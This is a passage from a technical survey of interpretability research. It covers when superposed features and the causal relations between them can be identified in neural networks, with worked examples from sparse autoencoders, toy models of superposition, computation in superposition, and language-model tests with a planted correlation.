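y = b·x + c·u + e₂

Substituting the first line into the second gives

(x, y) = (1, b)e₁ + (a, c + ab)u + (0, 1)e₂

Here two recorded variables mix three independent sources, just as h = Wf mixes more features than there are neurons. Overcomplete ICA returns the three columns without labels. The column (0, 1) must belong to y's own noise, the only source that does not affect x. After rescaling, the other two are (1, b) and (1, b + c/a), and we cannot tell from the data which of them belongs to the hidden cause. If a = c = 1 and b = 0.5, the effect of x on y is either 0.5 or 1.5. If the sources were Gaussian, any value of b would fit. With more variables, and assuming no loops and no exact cancellations, the data still leave a finite list of candidate models.

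This method is the closest match to a causal model of superposed features with hidden common causes, but it does not return the features themselves when they are correlated. Suppose the language of a document drives both a French feature and a Paris feature. The independent sources are then the language and whatever else affects each feature separately. ICA would return the French and Paris directions, plus a direction for the language that is a weighted sum of the two. A researcher might easily mistake this extra direction for a third feature. Estimates also become less reliable as the number of sources grows, and a language model may have many thousands.

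### Sparse features

Sparsity helps recover the feature values as well as the directions. Shi and colleagues compare how wide a layer must be for two kinds of decoder to recover any k active features out of d when W is known. A single fixed linear readout needs a width that grows roughly as k², while a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation needs only about k·log(d/k), provided the directions are suitably arranged. For 100 active features out of a million, those widths are 10,000 and about 900, ignoring constants.

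A simpler guarantee depends only on overlap. If μ is the largest absolute overlap between any two unit-length directions, minimising the sum of absolute feature values recovers up to k active features whenever

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

This test is conservative. When there are far more features than dimensions, it can guarantee recovery for at most about √m active features, even when recovery would succeed for many more.

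When W is unknown, a uniqueness theorem by Hillar and Sommer (2015) applies if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent and the recordings contain enough varied examples of every combination of k active features. Any dictionary of the same size that also rebuilds each recording from k features must then have the same directions, up to order and scale. The theorem does not require the features to be statistically independent, so it still holds when they share hidden common causes, as long as those causes never make a combination impossible.

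Some combinations of features are impossible, however: a text cannot mention a poodle without mentioning a dog. Shi and colleagues describe Chanin and colleagues' derivation of how this affects a sparse autoencoder. Suppose the dog and poodle directions, w₁ and w₂, are perpendicular. The activation is then 0 for texts without dogs, w₁ for texts that mention only other dogs, and w₁ + w₂ for texts that mention poodles. The autoencoder can reconstruct a poodle text's activation by adding w₁ and w₂, which takes two active entries, or it can learn w₁ + w₂ as a single dictionary direction, which takes one. Both solutions reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty.

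In this outcome, called absorption, the dictionary's dog entry does not activate on poodles. The original features are positively correlated, because a poodle is always a dog, but the learned dog and poodle entries never activate together. In a causal graph over the learned entries, each would appear to suppress the other.

Chanin and colleagues found that, in Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B, a learned feature for words beginning with S did not respond to "short". A separate feature for "short" carried the information about its first letter. Deleting that separate feature lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to other letters, by more than 6, while deleting any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. This is good evidence for absorption in one feature of one autoencoder.

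A lower training loss also does not mean that an autoencoder is closer to the true features. Shi and colleagues cite an example from Makelov and colleagues, who generated data from two features. A random dictionary with 1,000 entries achieved a better combined score for error and sparsity than the best dictionary with two.

### Pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*, replace single activations with differences between the activations of two related texts:

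h′ − h = W(f′ − f)

Subtracting one text's activations from another's cancels the features that have the same value in both. The sparse shift autoencoder is trained to explain the remaining differences with as few feature changes as possible, and nobody has to label which concepts changed.

Suppose some pairs change features 1 and 2, and others change features 2 and 3. The differences in the first group span the plane containing w₁ and w₂, those in the second span the plane containing w₂ and w₃, and the two planes meet along w₂. A third group that changes features 1 and 3 identifies w₁ and w₃ in the same way. In general, the directions are identifiable up to order and scale if, for every feature, the pairs that leave it unchanged collectively change all the others.

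This method does not require independent features, because the changes in a pair may be correlated. However, all the features that vary across the dataset must have linearly independent directions, so there can be at most m of them. The network may contain many more features, provided they stay constant within each pair.

### What next-token prediction recovers

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) assumed that a structural causal model generates a language model's training text, and tested whether the language model had learned to represent the causal model's unobserved variables. They used a synthetic grid-navigation task for which they knew the causal model exactly. This gave probing a clearer target, since the probed property had a defined causal role in producing the text. But a variable that influences a text need not influence anything inside a network that reads it.

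Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove a theorem of this kind for next-token prediction. In their model, a set of concepts with finitely many values generates both the context x and the next token. Any loop-free causal graph may connect the concepts, so one of them could be a common cause of all the rest. For a language model that predicts perfectly, the final activations satisfy

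h(x) ≈ A·[log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

The bracket contains the log probability, given the context, of each joint setting cᵢ of the concepts, A is a fixed matrix, and b is a constant vector. Activations therefore encode how likely each combination of concepts is, up to a linear map.

The proof requires that the model's token vectors vary enough to span the activation space, and that the context and next token together nearly determine the concepts. It also requires, which is harder to accept, that learning which of the tokens used in the proof occurred hardly changes the probabilities of the concepts. The matrix A is built from these changes, so keeping them small also weakens the term that carries information about the concepts, unless the token vectors are similarly close together.

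The theorem does not identify individual features. Thirty binary concepts have over a billion joint settings, while activations have at most some thousands of entries, so A cannot be inverted in general. The causal graph enters the theorem only through the probabilities, and the theorem provides no way to recover it. The theorem also allows for a hidden common cause but provides no way to detect one.

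Liu and colleagues tested consequences of the theorem. In simulations with random graphs averaging one to three arrows per concept, linear classifiers could recover the concepts from the learned activations whichever graph generated the data. In Llama and Pythia language models, they used matched pairs to compute a difference vector and train a classifier for each of 27 two-valued concepts. Each classifier lined up with its own concept's vector and hardly at all with the others. This agrees with the theorem, but some of the agreement was to be expected because the classifiers and vectors came from the same pairs. They also compared sparse autoencoder features with the classifiers' outputs, and none of the four types of autoencoder reached an average correlation of 0.8.

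### Estimating relations between features

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, go further and estimate causal relations between features. For the token at position t, their model is

hₜ = Wfₜ
fₜ = B₁fₜ₋₁ + B₂fₜ₋₂ + … + Mfₜ + eₜ

The matrices B₁, B₂ and so on contain the effects of features at earlier tokens, M contains effects within the same token, and eₜ is noise. The effects in M must not form loops.

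Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The noise terms are independent of one another and over time.
- At most one noise term is Gaussian.
- The feature directions are linearly independent, so there are no more features than neurons (and the matrix for the longest delay is invertible).
- Effects die away over time.

The proof first uses correlations between activations at different positions to determine how activations evolve, and then uses non-Gaussianity to identify the noise up to order and sign. The theorem does not identify the features, because an invertible matrix S remains unknown. If W, M and B₁ fit the data, so do WS, M̂ and B₁S, where I − M̂ = (I − M)S.

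To remove S, Song and colleagues add a condition on the pattern of same-token effects. Every column of M must either be all zeros or have a nonzero entry in a row where all other columns are zero, and the estimated M must be sparse. They state that the features are then identifiable up to order and scale.

A case with two features contradicts this. Let feature 1 raise feature 2 within the same token with strength c, and let each feature also influence its own next value, with strengths b₁ and b₂. This meets the condition. Now define a new feature g₂ = f₂ − c·f₁. The activations can be written in two ways:

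f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ = f₁(w₁ + c·w₂) + g₂w₂

In the second version, neither feature affects the other within a token. Instead, feature 1 has a different direction, w₁ + c·w₂, and gains a delayed effect on g₂ of strength b₂c. Both versions have the same independent noise and fit every recording equally well. A sparsity penalty on M favours the second version, because its M is empty. Penalising the delayed effects as well still favours it, because b₂ must lie between −1 and 1, which makes the added delayed effect weaker than the same-token effect it replaces.

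This ambiguity is central to the problem of superposed features. In one model feature 1 influences feature 2, while in the other feature 1 has a direction that overlaps more with feature 2's. Researchers cannot distinguish the two models from recordings without a further assumption, such as that the directions are perpendicular. Adding a vector to the activations would not distinguish them either, because both models predict the same later activations. The researcher would have to specify beforehand which vector counts as changing feature 1 alone.

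Song and colleagues also give a weaker result that this example does not contradict. If same-token effects occur only within separate groups of features, each group is identifiable as a group, even though the features inside it are not. In an earlier version of the paper, they relied on a theorem for nonlinear models. In the later version, they show that one of the theorem's conditions can never hold in a linear model with any same-token effect.

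### Tests of the estimated relations

In the smallest test, with three features in three dimensions, Song and colleagues closely recovered both kinds of effect. The theorem requires effects to die away over time, and the ones they chose would not have, but each simulated sequence had only two steps. In larger simulations with up to 1,024 dimensions, the recovered features had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. One earlier method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, and another could not go beyond 16.

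They then fitted the model to activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, over 50 million tokens, allowing delays of up to 20 tokens. To check the result, they picked pairs of features that should be related in certain kinds of text. In American legal rulings, for example, "APPEALS" near the beginning tends to lead to "AFFIRMED" near the end. They scored each pair by dividing its estimated effect by the standard deviation of all the estimated effects, and compared the results with those of a regression on ordinary sparse autoencoder features.

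| Type of text | Song and colleagues' model | Autoencoder plus regression |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 19.95 | 0.54 |
| XML | 8.63 | 0.94 |
| Email | 2.66 | 0.74 |

The expected relations stand out much more clearly in the new model, though a method that keeps most other effects close to zero will do well on this measure. The model detects a regularity of legal writing, and nobody switched the "appeals" feature on or off to see whether the "affirmed" feature changed.

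Hidden common causes are a serious rival explanation here, but the model assumes there are none by requiring independent noise terms. A common cause can appear only as one of the features, and it then counts towards the limit of one feature per neuron. A document's genre, for example, persists from token to token, so it could raise the "appeals" feature early on and the "affirmed" feature later, and the model would then include a delayed effect of the first on the second. Song and colleagues observe that strongly related features tend to be active in very similar prompts, which is what a shared genre would produce.

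The main examples also fall outside the theorem because their 3,072 feature directions cannot be linearly independent in a layer with 768 dimensions. The meaning of the nodes is also uncertain. Feature 2592 stands for a court's location in one reported relation, and for "research", "magazine" and "module" in others.

### Searching for hidden common causes

Spirtes and colleagues developed the Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm in the 1990s for data that may have hidden common causes. It starts with a graph that connects every pair of variables. It removes the connection between two variables if they are independent, with or without holding other variables fixed, and then infers the arrowheads from those independencies.

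Suppose A influences only X, B influences only Y, and a hidden cause influences both X and Y. A is correlated with X, and X with Y, but A is independent of Y. If X influenced Y, A would be correlated with Y through X, so X does not influence Y. Likewise, B is independent of X, so Y does not influence X. FCI therefore connects X and Y with a bidirected edge. Where the independencies don't determine an edge's direction, FCI marks the undetermined end with a circle.

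FCI assumes faithfulness, which fails for readouts because some of them determine the others. In the two-neuron layer, FCI would keep all three edges between the readouts and put a circle at every end, leaving the causal relations between them undetermined. In a layer of 768 neurons, any 768 linearly independent readouts determine all the rest, so with thousands of readouts FCI could remove edges that reflect real causal relations.

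The algorithm also needs variables that serve as A and B, each affecting only one of the two features. Researchers may be able to supply them by varying the prompts, but they would need to change a text in a way that affects only one of two entangled features.

### Features that differ between training runs

A graph of features is hard to interpret if its nodes change whenever someone retrains the autoencoder. The blog post *Understanding Language Models 2* (Song, 2026) therefore recommends establishing that features are stable before estimating relations between them, then testing those relations with interventions.

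Estimates of how many features recur across autoencoders trained from different random starting values vary widely. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues compared two autoencoders with 3,072 features each, and that 94 percent of the features in one had a match in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 percent of them. The second comparison used far larger autoencoders and a stricter test, matching features one to one.

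An arrow can recur only if both of the features it connects recur. If features recurred independently, about 88 percent of possible arrows could recur when 94 percent of features did, but only 9 percent could when 30 percent of features did.

The training method also matters, but the evidence on it conflicts. *Understanding Language Models 2* favours TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, because they can more easily meet the conditions of uniqueness theorems. Paulo and Belrose, however, found TopK autoencoders less stable than those trained with an ordinary sparsity penalty. High agreement between runs can also be an artefact of giving every run the same starting values, as Shi and colleagues describe for one type of autoencoder.

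*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. Features that rarely reappeared had little individual effect, but they were not simply noise, because they lay in low-dimensional subspaces that did reappear. Different runs seem to produce different axes within the same region of activation space. In synthetic data with known features, autoencoders recovered such a subspace but not the features in it.

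*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves a similar result for linear autoencoders. All optimal solutions for a given sample share the same subspace, and the training procedure determines the coordinates within it.

The causal graph depends on which axes are chosen as features. Suppose feature 1 influences a later feature with strength 1, and feature 2, which is perpendicular to feature 1, has no effect on it. If another run produces axes in the same plane but rotated by 45 degrees, both of its features will influence the later one, each with a strength of about 0.71. The squared strengths still add up to 1, so the plane as a whole affects the later feature equally strongly in both runs. When different runs recover the same subspaces but not the same axes within them, a graph with subspaces as its nodes is therefore more defensible than one with a node for every feature.

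### Concepts that must change for behaviour to change

Goyal and colleagues narrow the problem by looking only for concepts that affect a chosen behaviour. In their running example, a language model predicts from a short biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters. For occupations in between, it is more likely to answer yes for men than for women. This gives four groups of texts, which researchers can form from the model's answers without labelling gender or occupation.

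The method makes two assumptions. First, the probability of behaviour group k depends on the concept values z through

p(k | z) ∝ exp(vₖ·z)

where vₖ is a vector of weights for that group. This identifies the concepts up to an invertible linear map and a constant shift. Comparing the groups' log probabilities yields one equation fewer than there are groups, so the number of groups must exceed the number of concepts.

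Second, each concept must have a pair of groups where changing that concept alone can move some text from one group to the other, and changing any other single concept never can. Gender is that concept for the two middle groups, and occupation is that concept for the highest and lowest. The model is trained to find pairs of texts from different groups that differ in only one concept. If both assumptions hold, the concepts are identifiable up to order and scale.

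On synthetic data with two concepts and a linear mixture, the recovered concepts had an average correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.76 for a plain autoencoder. The method's advantage was smaller in the hardest setting, with three concepts and a dense nonlinear mixture, where it scored 0.89 and the better of two simpler methods scored 0.86. Goyal and colleagues also applied the method to refusals by Llama-3.1-8B, but the true concepts there are unknown and nobody can check the second assumption.

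Looking only at relevant concepts avoids much of the difficulty of superposition, since a layer may hold far more features than dimensions while only two or three affect a given behaviour. Neither assumption requires the concepts to be independent, so they may share a hidden cause, but the method does not estimate relations between concepts and would not detect that cause. The method is also less causal than its name suggests, because the changes that define a concept take place in an assumed high-level model of the behaviour, and the training objective uses only recorded activations and answers. A separate experiment is needed to test whether moving the network's activations along a recovered direction would change its answer.

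## Toy networks whose true features are known

In a toy network, the experimenter chooses the features and generates their values, so recovered features can be compared with a correct list, which nobody can do for a language model. Causal claims are just as easy to check. If a graph implies that feature 2 has no effect on the network's output for feature 1, the experimenter can test this by switching feature 2 on in the input and running the network again.

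### From a few features to many

Most later experiments adapt the networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The input is a list f of d independent features. Each is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wf, and reconstructs it with the same matrix:

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

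Here b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on features the experimenters declared important.

With 20 features, five dimensions and no sparsity, the trained ReLU network stored the five most important features along perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen. A network without the ReLU does the same at any level of sparsity. As Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, the ReLU network stored more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Features appeared to jump abruptly between being absent, sharing a dimension and having their own.

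Inputs with a single active feature explain most of this behaviour. If only feature 2 is active, it adds (w₁·w₂)f₂ to the output for feature 1, which should be zero. The ReLU removes this error if the overlap w₁·w₂ is negative. A negative bias also removes a small positive overlap, though it weakens every genuine signal too. Without the ReLU, overlaps of either sign cause errors, and storing more features than dimensions never helps. Inputs with several active features still cause errors, but such inputs become rarer as sparsity increases.

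### Whether a feature is there depends on the decoder

A short calculation shows why a ReLU decoder beats every linear one in the earlier example of two features in one dimension, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is on with probability p. The ReLU decoder fails only when both features are on, which has probability p². Since each feature has variance p(1 − p), the decoder explains a fraction

1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

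of that variance, which approaches 1 as p shrinks. For the best linear decoder, the fraction is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the answer is 1/2 for every p. Feature 2 contributes half the variance of h, and a linear decoder has no way to ignore it.

Whether feature 1 counts as present therefore depends on the decoder. The ReLU result is more relevant to what the network can use, because the network's later layers also contain nonlinear functions.

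*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which each feature adds a multiple of its direction to the activations, from linear accessibility, in which a linear probe can recover the feature's value. The direction a feature writes can differ from the probe vector that reads it, which matters when editing activations. Suppose "cat" has the written direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (1/2, √3/2). The probes (1, −1/√3) for cat and (0, 2/√3) for happy recover both features without interference, although the written directions overlap. Adding cat's written direction raises the cat readout by 1 and leaves happy unchanged, but adding cat's probe vector lowers the happy readout by 2/3. An accurate probe can therefore be a poor direction for steering, even when a layer has at least as many dimensions as features.

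When a layer has more features than dimensions, linear probes cannot remove all interference. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function after each probe does not greatly increase the number of features a layer can support. This is consistent with the ReLU's success above because their theorem requires a correct answer for every input with up to k active features, whereas the ReLU decoder does well on average but fails whenever both features are on.

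That failure is also a causal effect. If feature 1 is on and the experimenter switches feature 2 on, h falls from 1 to 0 and the network recovers neither feature. Adding −1 directly to h gives the same result, as the mixing graph predicts. The two features are independent in the data, so a graph fitted only to their joint distribution would have no edge between them and would omit this effect.

### Correlated features can help each other

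Real features are rarely independent. When Elhage and colleagues made features switch on together, the network placed them along perpendicular directions if there was room. With less room, it placed them side by side, and with even less, it merged them into a single direction. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) replaced the artificial features with words from Wikipedia. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, after removing common ones such as prepositions, and divided the text into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs. Each block became a list of 10,000 features, one per word, with value 1 if the word appears in the block and 0 otherwise. They trained a ReLU network like the one above to compress and reconstruct about 1.6 million of these lists. The correlations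 between features therefore come from real text, but the true features are still known.

A two-feature case shows how interference can help. Suppose a hidden common cause always switches features 1 and 2 on and off together, and the layer has one dimension. If both directions equal 1/√2, the network's reconstruction of feature 1 is

f̂₁ = f₁/2 + f₂/2

and feature 2 has the same formula. On the training data this is exact, and half of each reconstruction is interference. More generally, if the features vary within only m dimensions, a linear network can arrange their directions so that interference supplies exactly the part of each feature that its own signal lacks.

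Weight decay, a standard training penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours projecting features onto shared dimensions over storing them separately. Storing d features separately and filtering out the interference takes directions of about length one, so the squared weights add up to about d. Projecting the features onto m shared dimensions gives a sum of only m. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the first sum is 50 times the second.

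The trained networks matched this account. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters such as sports, verbs and proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. A linear decoder explained 98 percent of the variance in the month features even though none of their directions were perpendicular.

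Interference from other words in a text could improve a word's reconstruction. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it with a value of 0.2 instead of 1. Related words such as "December" raised that value, and the other words in the text improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the validation samples containing "Christmas". The percentage was the same for "Beatles", which the network could hardly reconstruct from the word alone. The ReLU and a negative bias still suppressed "Christmas" in wintry passages that did not contain it.

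These geometric patterns are a poor guide to how well the network stores a feature. Even words with less than 30 percent of their variance explained formed sensible clusters. Circles can also form when the inputs are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues trained other networks on such inputs to add numbers modulo 113 and to give the compass direction from one US city to another. The number embeddings formed circles and the city embeddings formed a map, because the networks stored quantities they needed for the task, such as an angle or a coordinate. The intact city network was 98 percent accurate. Keeping only the directions for the cities' coordinates lowered its accuracy to 93 percent, and removing only those directions lowered it to 22 percent.

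Correlations in the data shaped the overlaps, which is the important result for a causal reading. In the text, "December" and "Christmas" are correlated mainly because both depend on the subject of the passage. Inserting "December" into a passage does not insert "Christmas", so a bidirected edge naturally represents their relationship. In the trained network, however, switching on the "December" input raises the reconstruction of "Christmas", so training has turned a correlation due to a common cause into a directed effect.

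Correlation in the data helped to produce the overlap between directions, so both can be part of the explanation for why two readouts rise together. A network trained on different text would have different overlaps, and so a different graph of effects. The two-feature case also shows that a causal model's perfect fit to the training data is poor evidence that it will predict the effects of edits. A model in which the hidden cause drives two separate outputs fits every training example. If the experimenter switches feature 2 off and leaves feature 1 on, this model predicts 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, but the network reconstructs both at 1/2.

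### Connections that arise from compression

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, treat the original toy network as a compressed circuit. The ideal circuit copies each feature to its own output and has no other connections. The trained network's effective weights are the entries of

U = WᵀW

which generally connect every input feature to every output. Their first example has 100 features in 20 dimensions, so U has 10,000 entries, only 100 of which correspond to connections in the ideal circuit. If all the directions had length one, the squares of the other 9,900 entries would add up to at least 400, compared with 100 for the intended connections.

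A graph drawn from these weights would contain many edges with no function. Intervening would not necessarily show which ones they are, because changing one feature really does change the signal that reaches another feature's output through an interference weight. Elhage and colleagues found that small, deliberately harmful changes to the input did more than three times as much damage once superposition had formed. An experiment can therefore confirm that an edge exists without showing that it contributes to the task.

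Olah and colleagues consider two ways to identify the functional weights. The first is to compare U with the weights of the ideal circuit and count the difference as interference. The second is to delete one weight at a time and count it as functional if the loss gets worse. The two can give different results when words are correlated. For example, the ideal copying circuit has no connection from "December" to "Christmas", so that weight is interference by the first definition, but it is functional by the second if deleting it makes the reconstruction worse.

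Comparing training runs is another possible test. When Olah and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting points, the intended weights were large in both, while the interference weights looked unrelated. But the features in that experiment were independent. Overlaps caused by correlations in the data should recur across runs, so agreement between runs would not show that a connection belongs to the ideal circuit.

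Discarding small weights is also unreliable. In a second toy network that compressed a more complicated circuit of 128 features into 16 dimensions, the real and interference weights overlapped in size. Testing every weight individually is impractical at scale, since ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Estimates that need less computation, such as a weight's average effect on its target, recovered much of the total benefit from real weights in the toy network. Olah and colleagues call all of these results preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in them.

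### Interpretable features with no effect

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a fragment of English. Less is known in advance about these networks, because the grammar of each language is known but the features inside the network are not. More than 99 percent of the strings the networks generated were valid.

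Sparse autoencoders trained on the first layer's output learned dictionary entries with clear meanings. One entry for the arithmetic network was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete, and one for the English network was active only on adjectives. Menon and colleagues then fixed one entry at a chosen value, rebuilt the activations from the dictionary and let the network continue.

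If the arithmetic entry controlled the count, a high value should have made the network stop after one more expression. Menon and colleagues report four sequences that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. The network produced the correct number each time, whether the entry was set to its maximum, zero or minus its maximum. Changing the adjective entry had no visible effect on the mix of parts of speech or on grammaticality.

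The count still matters to the network, which could hardly complete expressions so reliably without tracking it. The entry may be a copy that later computation bypasses, or one of several signals carrying the same information. Changing one redundant signal may have no effect even if the network depends on the whole group.

As a remedy, Menon and colleagues add a term to the autoencoder's training loss. It takes the dictionary values l₁ and l₂ of two similar tokens from the same sequence, blends them in proportion λ, and penalises

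‖g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) − [λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)]‖²

where g converts dictionary values into the network's output scores. The penalty is small if blending the two sets of dictionary values blends the outputs in the same proportion.

With this penalty term, changing the adjective entry shifted the parts of speech in the predicted way (in this grammar, only a noun can follow an adjective), but far fewer sentences were grammatical once the shift became large. The penalty also favours features with a nearly linear effect on the output. In English, it produced entries for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, whose possible next words do not depend on earlier context. It found no such features for brackets or arithmetic, where the network has to keep track of earlier tokens. The penalty makes a recovered feature more likely to have an effect, but it can miss features whose effects depend on context.

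### Storing features and computing with them

A network that reconstructs its input only has to preserve features, but a language model also has to compute new ones, such as whether a prompt both asks for instructions and concerns a dangerous subject. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing many features takes far more neurons than storing them.

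A counting argument shows that computing features can require far more neurons than storing them. Consider a network design that can output d′ pairwise ANDs in any order by changing only its parameters. There are d′! orders, so the parameters must hold roughly d′ log d′ bits. A network with a fixed number of layers of width m has about m² parameters, each holding a limited number of bits. The width must therefore be at least of order √(d′ log d′), whereas storing d′ sparse features requires only order log d′. For a million features, ignoring constants, this means about 4,500 neurons to compute them and 20 to store them. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the lower bound. The bound applies to a design that must handle every ordering, so a particular function may need fewer neurons.

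*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a network that computes the AND of every pair of inputs. Using one neuron per pair would require 499,500 neurons for 1,000 inputs. In the paper's design, each neuron instead receives a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are active. Averaging all the neurons connected to both inputs 1 and 2 shows whether both are on. Other active inputs cause some interference, but sparsity keeps it small. For n inputs, the number of neurons grows no faster than n^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors that can be very large at realistic sizes.

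Shi and colleagues point out that a linear readout can recover every pairwise AND in suitable random networks, so a successful probe for a combination of two features does not show that the network learned to compute it, let alone that anything downstream uses it.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute absolute values, which normally takes two neurons per feature. With 100 sparse features and 40 neurons, the network shared neurons between features. In one recurring pattern, a neuron shared by two features has input weights of 2 and −1/2 and output weights of 1/2 and 2. If feature 1 has value 1, the neuron contributes the correct 1 to output 1 but an unwanted 4 to output 2. A second neuron pushes output 2 below zero, and a ReLU then sets it to zero.

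This pattern can mislead a causal analysis because changing feature 1 has no effect on output 2 while both neurons are working, but has a strong effect once the second neuron is deleted. Methods that assume faithfulness rely on such cancellations being unlikely coincidences, but here training produced the cancellation because it lowers the error.

Researchers have disputed for longer whether another toy network computes in superposition. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to output ReLU(f) for each of 100 sparse features f. An obvious solution is to compute 50 features perfectly and ignore the rest. Their network had a lower error than this solution, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

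Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network also had a direct connection from input to output, which passed through directions that were not quite perpendicular. This made its task equivalent to training a plain network on the target

y = ReLU(f) + Mf

where the matrix M mixes small amounts of other features into each target. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. It also disappeared when they took a network trained with M and continued training it without M. The lower error was compatible with both explanations until they changed M.

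Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the direct connection and changed the loss from the square of the error to its fourth power. An error of 1 adds as much to squared loss as 100 errors of 0.1, but as much to fourth-power loss as 10,000 such errors. The new loss therefore penalises ignoring a feature completely much more heavily relative to small errors.

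| Target | Training loss | Result with 50 neurons and 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(f) + Mf | Squared error | Lower error than the obvious solution, but only because of M |
| ReLU(f) | Squared error | Half the features computed, half ignored |
| ReLU(f) | Fourth power of the error | All features computed about equally well |

In the last case, each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron is active for ten to twelve features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this code by taking the activation values produced by one feature and placing them on the neurons for another. In every pair they tried, the largest output switched to the second feature. The network consistently underestimates the correct values, so its computation is only approximate, but the swap is good evidence that the combination of active neurons identifies the feature. *Near-Floor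 Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes the whole dispute as being about which kind of decoding a trained network maintains.

### The gap between toy networks and language models

Toy networks are most useful as counterexamples. One toy network can refute the claim that interpretable dictionary entries always have causal effects, but it does not show how often interpretable entries in language models lack them. Likewise, a method that recovers the right features in a toy network might fail on a larger network whose features violate the method's assumptions.

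Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition and the mixture of single-feature and many-feature neurons would probably generalise, but they were much less sure about the exact geometric shapes. The solutions also depend heavily on the training objective, as the change from squared to fourth-power loss shows. Language models learn to predict tokens, which does not require them to reconstruct every feature of the input equally well, or at all.

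Training toy networks on realistic data makes them only somewhat more like language models. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles in a two-layer transformer, but they trained it to list the words that had already appeared, which is much simpler than predicting text. Their main experiments also define each feature as the presence of a word. A language model may use features that match no word or human label, and some features appear to be curved or to occupy several dimensions.

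The definition of an interference weight is also harder to apply to a language model, because nobody has an ideal circuit to compare it with. In a toy network, the experimenter specified that circuit and can subtract its weights from the learned ones. Researchers can still, in principle, delete connections between a language model's features and measure the loss, but the result depends on having found the right features.

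## Language models tested with a planted common cause

Nobody has a correct list of the features in a language model, but experimenters can run a real model on sentences written to have known properties. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* and made two of the properties correlated. They did so to test how well probes and sparse autoencoders separate concepts that tend to occur together, and whether steering one concept affects the others.

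### The planted correlation

A grammar with a probability for each rule generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence is labeled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science. Most of the measures treat each of the eleven values as a separate yes-or-no label.

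By default, each concept's values are about equally common, and the concepts are independent. To plant a correlation, Mueller and colleagues oversampled training sentences that were both scientific and positive. The concepts stayed uncorrelated in the test sentences, so an extracted feature that mixes science with positive sentiment scores lower on them.

A causal diagram of the training sentences would join science and positive sentiment with a bidirected edge to represent the hidden influence of the experimenters' sampling rule. The rule selects sentences and does not cause their properties, but the same joint frequencies could come from a hidden variable that made both properties more likely, or from a direct effect of science on positive sentiment. A method that learns only from the sentences cannot tell these cases apart.

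The study froze both language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and changed only the data used to train the probes and autoencoders. It therefore tests feature extraction under confounding. It cannot show whether the language models themselves contain a hidden common cause of science and sentiment, because their weights come from earlier training on other text. Planting a common cause in a language model would require training the model itself on skewed text. The toy networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia words are closer to that experiment.

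### Finding the concepts as the correlation rises

The main measure of recovery is the mean correlation coefficient. For each label, Mueller and colleagues found the extracted feature whose activation correlated most strongly with the label in the training data, then computed the correlation between the two on the test sentences. They averaged the results within each concept and then across the four concepts. A score of 1 means that each label has a feature that tracks it perfectly.

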